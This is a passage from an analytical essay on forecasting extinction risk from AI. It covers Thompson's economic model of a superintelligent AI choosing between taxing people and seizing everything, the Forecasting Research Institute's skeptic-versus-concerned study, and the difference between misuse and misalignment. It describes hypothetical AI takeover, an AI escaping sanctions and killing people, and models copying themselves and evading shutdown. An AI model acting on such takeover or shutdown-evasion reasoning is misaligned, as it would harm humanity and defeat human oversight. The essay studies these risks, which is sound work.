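Nobody had died, so this is a stronger reaction than Soares's view would suggest. But officials restricted who could use certain models and did not stop companies from training better ones. This shows that governments and companies can respond to evidence of dangerous abilities before a disaster. It is weaker evidence about whether they would keep up an expensive worldwide ban for decades.

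### After the lead is vast

If prevention and early defenses fail, people might still have something the AI wants. In Thompson's economic model, that is zinc, which the AI needs to make paperclips and can either buy or steal.

As long as governments can still punish theft, they might fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut it off from the internet. These threats deter the AI only if people would carry them out, which in the model means that punishing the theft costs them less than tolerating it. If an AI stole $10 billion worth of zinc and punishing it would cost the economy $50 billion, people would be better off accepting the loss. An AI that banks and power grids depended on could therefore get away with a lot, even if people could still switch it off. Thompson accepts that sanctions restrain only a moderately powerful AI, so they are useful only while its lead is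 small.

Once no government can punish the AI, people's best protection is the chance to flee to a rival AI. That protection disappears if the AIs cooperate, as Thompson acknowledges. It also works only if people can take most of what the AI values with them. Skilled workers can take their skills but not mines or farmland, so an AI that mainly wanted land would have little reason to keep them.

If people have nowhere to go, the AI's long-term interest may still protect them. Let G be what it gains by grabbing everything this year, T what it gains each year by taxing people moderately, and R what it gets each year after it has ruined them. Let δ be the value it places on a gain next year compared with the same gain today. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), while grabbing everything is worth G + δR/(1 − δ). The AI prefers to tax when

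δ ≥ (G − T) / (G − R)

For example, if G is 100, T is 40 and R is 10, the AI taxes people as long as δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. If δ is 0.9, meaning the AI values next year's zinc at 90 percent of this year's, it would get 400 from taxing and 190 from grabbing.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Giving AI only short-term goals to make it safer could therefore backfire if it became powerful anyway. But an AI also has to consider whether it will still be in charge next year. If it saw a 40 percent chance each year of losing its position to a rival, its discount factor δ could be no higher than 0.6, and in this example it would take everything at once.

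Thompson uses the economic principle of comparative advantage to defend the more important assumption, that human output is worth something to the AI. Even if the AI could mine zinc better than people, its computing power might be more useful for designing spacecraft, so it would leave the mining to people. But this principle does not guarantee that people's work is worth the land, food and energy that keep them alive. Horses could still pull carts after trucks and tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

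An AI that could replace people with machines might get more each year from the land without people (R) than from taxing them (T). In that case (G − T)/(G − R) would be greater than 1, and the AI would take everything however patient it was. If R were 50 instead of 10, for example, δ would have to be at least 1.2 for the AI to keep taxing people, which is impossible for an AI that values the future no more than the present.

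The model also leaves out a reason to kill people even when they are profitable. In Thompson's model, people can't act once they are trapped, so they pose no threat to the AI. Real people might build a rival AI. The ruling AI would then have to weigh the taxes it collects from them against that danger, though it could also take away their computers and let them live.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take what people own and no continuing interest in them. People can produce just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, and offer to make more only if the AI pays in advance. If trading is worth 40 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30, it will pay as long as it values the delayed goods at 75 percent or more of their immediate worth. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, but billions of separate people would find it much harder to keep their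 output low, because each could gain by producing a little more and hoping to escape notice.

Where the model predicts restraint, people survive, but under what Thompson calls a "rational autocrat," which is still a takeover. The model is therefore a much weaker objection to premise 2, that such a system would overcome people's resistance, than to the further step from takeover to extinction.

Thompson also considers an AI that is self-sufficient and harms people only as a side effect, for example by polluting the planet. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But this would work only if people owned something the AI wanted and could not take. A self-sufficient AI needs no human labor or goods. People could promise not to interfere with it, but that promise would be worth less to the AI as its lead grew.

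## Does the argument leave only a question for machine learning experts?

If a vastly superhuman AI could overcome every weapon, safeguard and bargain, forecasters might reasonably stop studying those things and ask machine learning researchers how likely such an AI is and what it would want. This might also explain why so many outsiders give extinction a low probability, since they would be wrong to expect humanity to win or survive the struggle. But some of them may instead doubt that anyone will build a vastly superhuman AI with hostile goals, and premise 1 is no reason for them to change their minds.

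### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many members of this group.

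Participants debated online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the matter. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this narrowly as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive would not necessarily count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected to this focus, saying extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

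| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
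| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, and no one in the group raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously. One of these three went from 60 percent to 30 percent. So even some specialists thought political news was a good reason to change their forecasts, which is hard to reconcile with the strong reading.

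Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. Adversarial collaborations often fail to change people's minds anyway. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, and only about 34 percent of responses clearly reported a change of belief.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. For example, someone who gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance might see a 20 percent chance of good news that would lower the estimate to 6 percent. Without it, the estimate would rise to about 30 percent. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside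 the laboratory. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. After that, the skeptics most wanted to know whether a technology capable of killing everyone was likely to exist by 2100. Several of the concerned group's top questions were about alignment. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25 percent to 2 percent. According to the report's main text, the median skeptic's estimate would not change, although an appendix shows that seven out of ten skeptics would become less worried.

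We would expect roughly this pattern if the concerned group took the non-technical links for granted and the skeptics did not. But we cannot tell from it how much of the gap those links explain.

### How much of the gap could the argument close?

The concerned group's final estimate, 20 percent, is about 167 times the skeptics' 0.12 percent. Each group's estimate is T × L, where T is the probability that a misaligned AI moves against humanity by 2100, and L is the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe if it does. If the argument persuaded the skeptics that L was 1, their estimate would rise to their value of T.

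For the skeptics to end up at 20 percent, their original L must have been

0.12 / 20 = 0.6 percent

They would have had to agree that there was a one-in-five chance of a misaligned AI attacking humanity, and be 99.4 percent sure that people would stop it or recover. If they were less sure, the argument would close less of the gap.

| Skeptics' original L | Their estimate if L becomes 100% | Remaining gap |
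|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 20% | None |
| 5% | 2.4% | 8-fold |
| 12% | 1% | 20-fold |
| 50% | 0.24% | 83-fold |

The forecasts of mass death give some idea of L. The median skeptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity at 1 percent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12 percent. If nearly every such catastrophe would involve deaths on that scale, dividing the second figure by the first gives about a 12 percent chance that a disaster of this size would become existential. The same calculation gives 63 percent for the concerned group. These figures are rough because they come from group medians.

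If both groups became certain that mass death would lead to an existential catastrophe, their estimates of existential catastrophe would be 1 percent and 32 percent. The gap would shrink from 167-fold to 32-fold, or by about a third on a logarithmic scale. The difficulty of killing the last survivors is therefore an important part of the disagreement, but most of it is about how likely mass death is in the first place.

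Some of the rest must concern whether people would stop the AI before it killed billions. To reach an L of 0.6 percent, the skeptics would have had to give the AI only a 5 percent chance of killing that many. That figure is not absurd, since the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's six premises gave the last three a combined probability of 0.5 percent, although those numbers were inconsistent with their overall estimate.

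However, the skeptics in the 2023 study also had serious doubts about the technical links. Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written disagreement was about how soon AI would become far more capable than people, how often it would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The first two are mainly technical. One skeptic, called Gus in the report, gave a 15 percent chance that a superintelligence would seek extinction, and thought a few other skeptics would consider that high.

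If a skeptic accepts Gus's 15 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of a vastly superhuman AI by 2100, then T is 3 percent. Accepting that such an AI would certainly win would raise this skeptic's estimate 25-fold, from 0.12 to 3 percent, but the concerned group's estimate would still be almost seven times as high. The study therefore suggests that the later links explain a substantial part of the gap, but gives little reason to think that the skeptics put them as low as 0.6 percent.

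Some skeptics may not have multiplied probabilities. In one recorded call, a skeptic named Blake said that existing safeguards did not look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Blake's opponent, Wesley, did not see how this fit with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley asked why humans should end up fine in 99 percent of those outcomes.

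Wesley's question is a good one, because being unable to predict the future is not a reason to expect it to go well. But if other skeptics think as Blake does, proving that one link is certain will not raise their estimates. They would first have to accept that a vastly superhuman AI makes most unforeseen outcomes bad.

### The same dispute on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* used language models to analyze what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and labeled every premise as a fact, forecast, definition, causal claim or value judgment. They then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones to find the premises that clashed.

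The researchers were most interested in "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement. Of these, 40 percent were about causal claims, 26 percent about forecasts and 11 percent about value judgments. Causal claims made up only 29 percent of the premises, and forecasts only 11 percent. So the optimists and pessimists mostly want the same outcome but disagree about how the world works and what will happen.

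These categories do not correspond to the links in the chain, because a causal claim could be about training an AI or defeating an army. A comparison of two guests is more helpful. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks people can manage the risk by developing AI gradually. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks it is impossible to control a superintelligence forever. The models found three root disagreements between them:

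- whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether a large number of well-behaved AIs could make failures recoverable
- whether humanity's past success at finding countermeasures is a useful guide when there may be no second chance

The first is mainly technical, and the other two are mainly about the world's response. LeCun expects, for example, that people's own AI assistants will block manipulation by hostile AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. But four further disagreements between the two men would disappear if they agreed on how gradually AI will improve. This supports the idea that the size of the capability lead people expect influences many of their other opinions about the risk.

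The podcast's host chose the guests, and most of them never debated each other. If they had, they might have resolved some of these disagreements or found new ones. Still, LeCun and Yampolskiy both have technical backgrounds and disagree even about the technical link, so a forecaster who deferred to the experts would have to choose which ones.

### Who can tell whether a vast lead is enough?

Astronomers could tell us almost everything we need to know about the risk of extinction from an asteroid 100 kilometers wide. They would only have to estimate the chance of a collision, because nobody seriously doubts that a collision would kill everyone. Knowledge of bunkers and food stocks would hardly change the forecast. If premise 1 is true, machine learning experts might similarly be able to tell us almost everything we need to know about the risk from vastly superhuman AI.

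But our confidence that the asteroid would kill everyone comes from physicists' calculations of impact energy and geologists' studies of craters and past extinctions. Skill at tracking asteroids would not have been enough. Similarly, premise 1 is a claim about war, economies and science. Researchers who train AI models learn about data, computer chips and learning algorithms, but that work doesn't teach them when armies surrender, how fast factories can expand or whether a disease could reach every island.

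It is easy to miss this because a forecaster who has already accepted premise 1 no longer needs such knowledge. A forecaster who is still deciding does. Suppose again that there is a 20 percent chance that someone builds a misaligned AI with a vast lead. If premise 1 is right, the AI has a 98 percent chance of causing extinction, and if it is wrong, the chance is 30 percent. Someone who is 70 percent confident in premise 1 should estimate the risk at

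0.20 × (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 15.5 percent

The estimate would rise to 19.6 percent if we learned that premise 1 was true, and fall to 6 percent if we learned it was false. Research outside machine learning could therefore cut the estimate by more than half, even for someone who initially thought the premise was probably true.

Nielsen (2025) says in *ASI existential risk* that it is hard to know how seriously to take many stories of catastrophe without being a biologist, chemist, physicist or computer security researcher, because outsiders lack a sense of how much power undiscovered technology might bring.

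One could reply that experts in older technologies are often the wrong people to ask about a new one. Nielsen himself mentions Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives. The nuclear physicists were right. Similarly, a general who knows how to defeat human armies might badly underestimate an AI. But the physicists' training only qualified them to predict whether the bomb would explode, not whether Japan would surrender, which depended on politics and war.

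### Judging the size of the lead

The best defense of machine learning experts is that they may be better at predicting how large the AI's lead will be. The risk depends heavily on the size of that lead, so their expertise would be valuable even if it covered nothing else.

There is some evidence that specialists have this advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked predictions that 169 people made in 2022. All 11 skeptics in the later study had taken part. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened in AI.

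| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

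Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The experts had given each of the four results between about two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but they all measure the same rapid progress, so the real advantage is much smaller.

The experts may also have done better because they expect technology in general to advance quickly. That expectation made them less accurate on the same tournament's questions about green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule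 that extended existing trends.

People's accuracy on these short-term questions also had almost no correlation with how much existential risk they expected. If the experts had forecast AI progress better because they generally understood the danger better, we might have expected the most accurate forecasters to be more worried. The results are therefore a reason to give experts' views on AI capabilities more weight, but not to adopt their estimates of extinction risk.

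AI's lead also depends on more than how capable it is. A machine learning researcher may correctly predict the abilities of the best model in 2030 without knowing whether banks and armies will be using something similar to defend themselves. One member of the concerned group said the skeptics' most interesting point was how long it may take to integrate AI into the economy. Such a delay would keep a hostile AI away from factories and weapons, but it could also leave people without AI defenses.

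### Whose goals would the AI pursue?

Even if the risk depended entirely on technical questions, alignment would not be the only important one. Premise 1 is just as true of a system that follows someone's orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that anyone who controlled an aligned AI capable of dominating humanity could use it to take over. They might do so secretly, or have the AI persuade people to accept them as leaders. An operator could not do this with a badly misaligned AI, because it would not reliably obey.

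An invented example shows why progress on alignment makes this more important. Suppose someone has built a vastly superhuman AI. If it is misaligned, it has a 98 percent chance of taking over. If it is aligned, there is a 10 percent chance that its controllers use it to take over.

| Chance of misalignment | Takeover by the AI | Takeover by its controllers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39.2% | 6% | 45.2% |
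| 10% | 9.8% | 9% | 18.8% |

Better alignment cuts the total risk by more than half, so it is well worth having. But the controllers' share of the risk rises from 13 percent to 48 percent. Reducing that part of the risk requires knowing how companies, governments and armies limit the people who run them.

These are probabilities of takeover. Extinction through misuse would require someone who wanted everyone to die or was reckless enough to cause it. In the 2023 study, the concerned group considered misuse a small part of the danger. Their median forecasts for 2100 were 12 percent for an AI intentionally causing extinction, 3 percent for an AI doing so unintentionally, and 0.5 percent for people deliberately using AI to do it. The skeptics' figures were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 percent, so they considered human misuse the most likely of the three.

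Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power AI would confer, whether people or machines used it. He points out that some people have tried to bring about the apocalypse. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, tried to make chemical and biological weapons, and had enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over 4 million people. Its attacks killed dozens. A superintelligence could supply the competence that such groups have lacked. If a million people had access to a suitable AI and one person in 10 million would use it to try to end the world, there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one of them would try. With 100 million users, an attempt would be almost certain.

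But if so many people had superintelligent AI, no user would have a vast lead over all the others, so premise 1 would not imply that an attacker would win. Nielsen's argument instead depends on there being a weapon that is much easier to make than to stop. He gives reasons to take this possibility seriously, with examples such as engineered viruses and "mirror" bacteria, whose reversed molecules might let them escape the immune system. Whether any such weapon could defeat defenders who also had superintelligent AI is largely a question for biologists and physicists.

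Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment research may increase the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI to give answers that people prefer. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become very popular, which helped start a race toward superintelligence. People can also adapt the same techniques for military use, or retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

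This is a reasonable worry about the side effects of alignment research, but it doesn't make alignment unnecessary. If a vastly superhuman AI were misaligned, its owners' good intentions would not protect anyone. Nielsen accepts that keeping control of AI may well be useful, and mainly objects to treating it as the whole of safety. *Misalignment or misuse?* concludes that many current alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse easier, but that better techniques could avoid this. It recommends making models harder to manipulate, developing ways to restrain AIs that may be misaligned, and above all improving governance.
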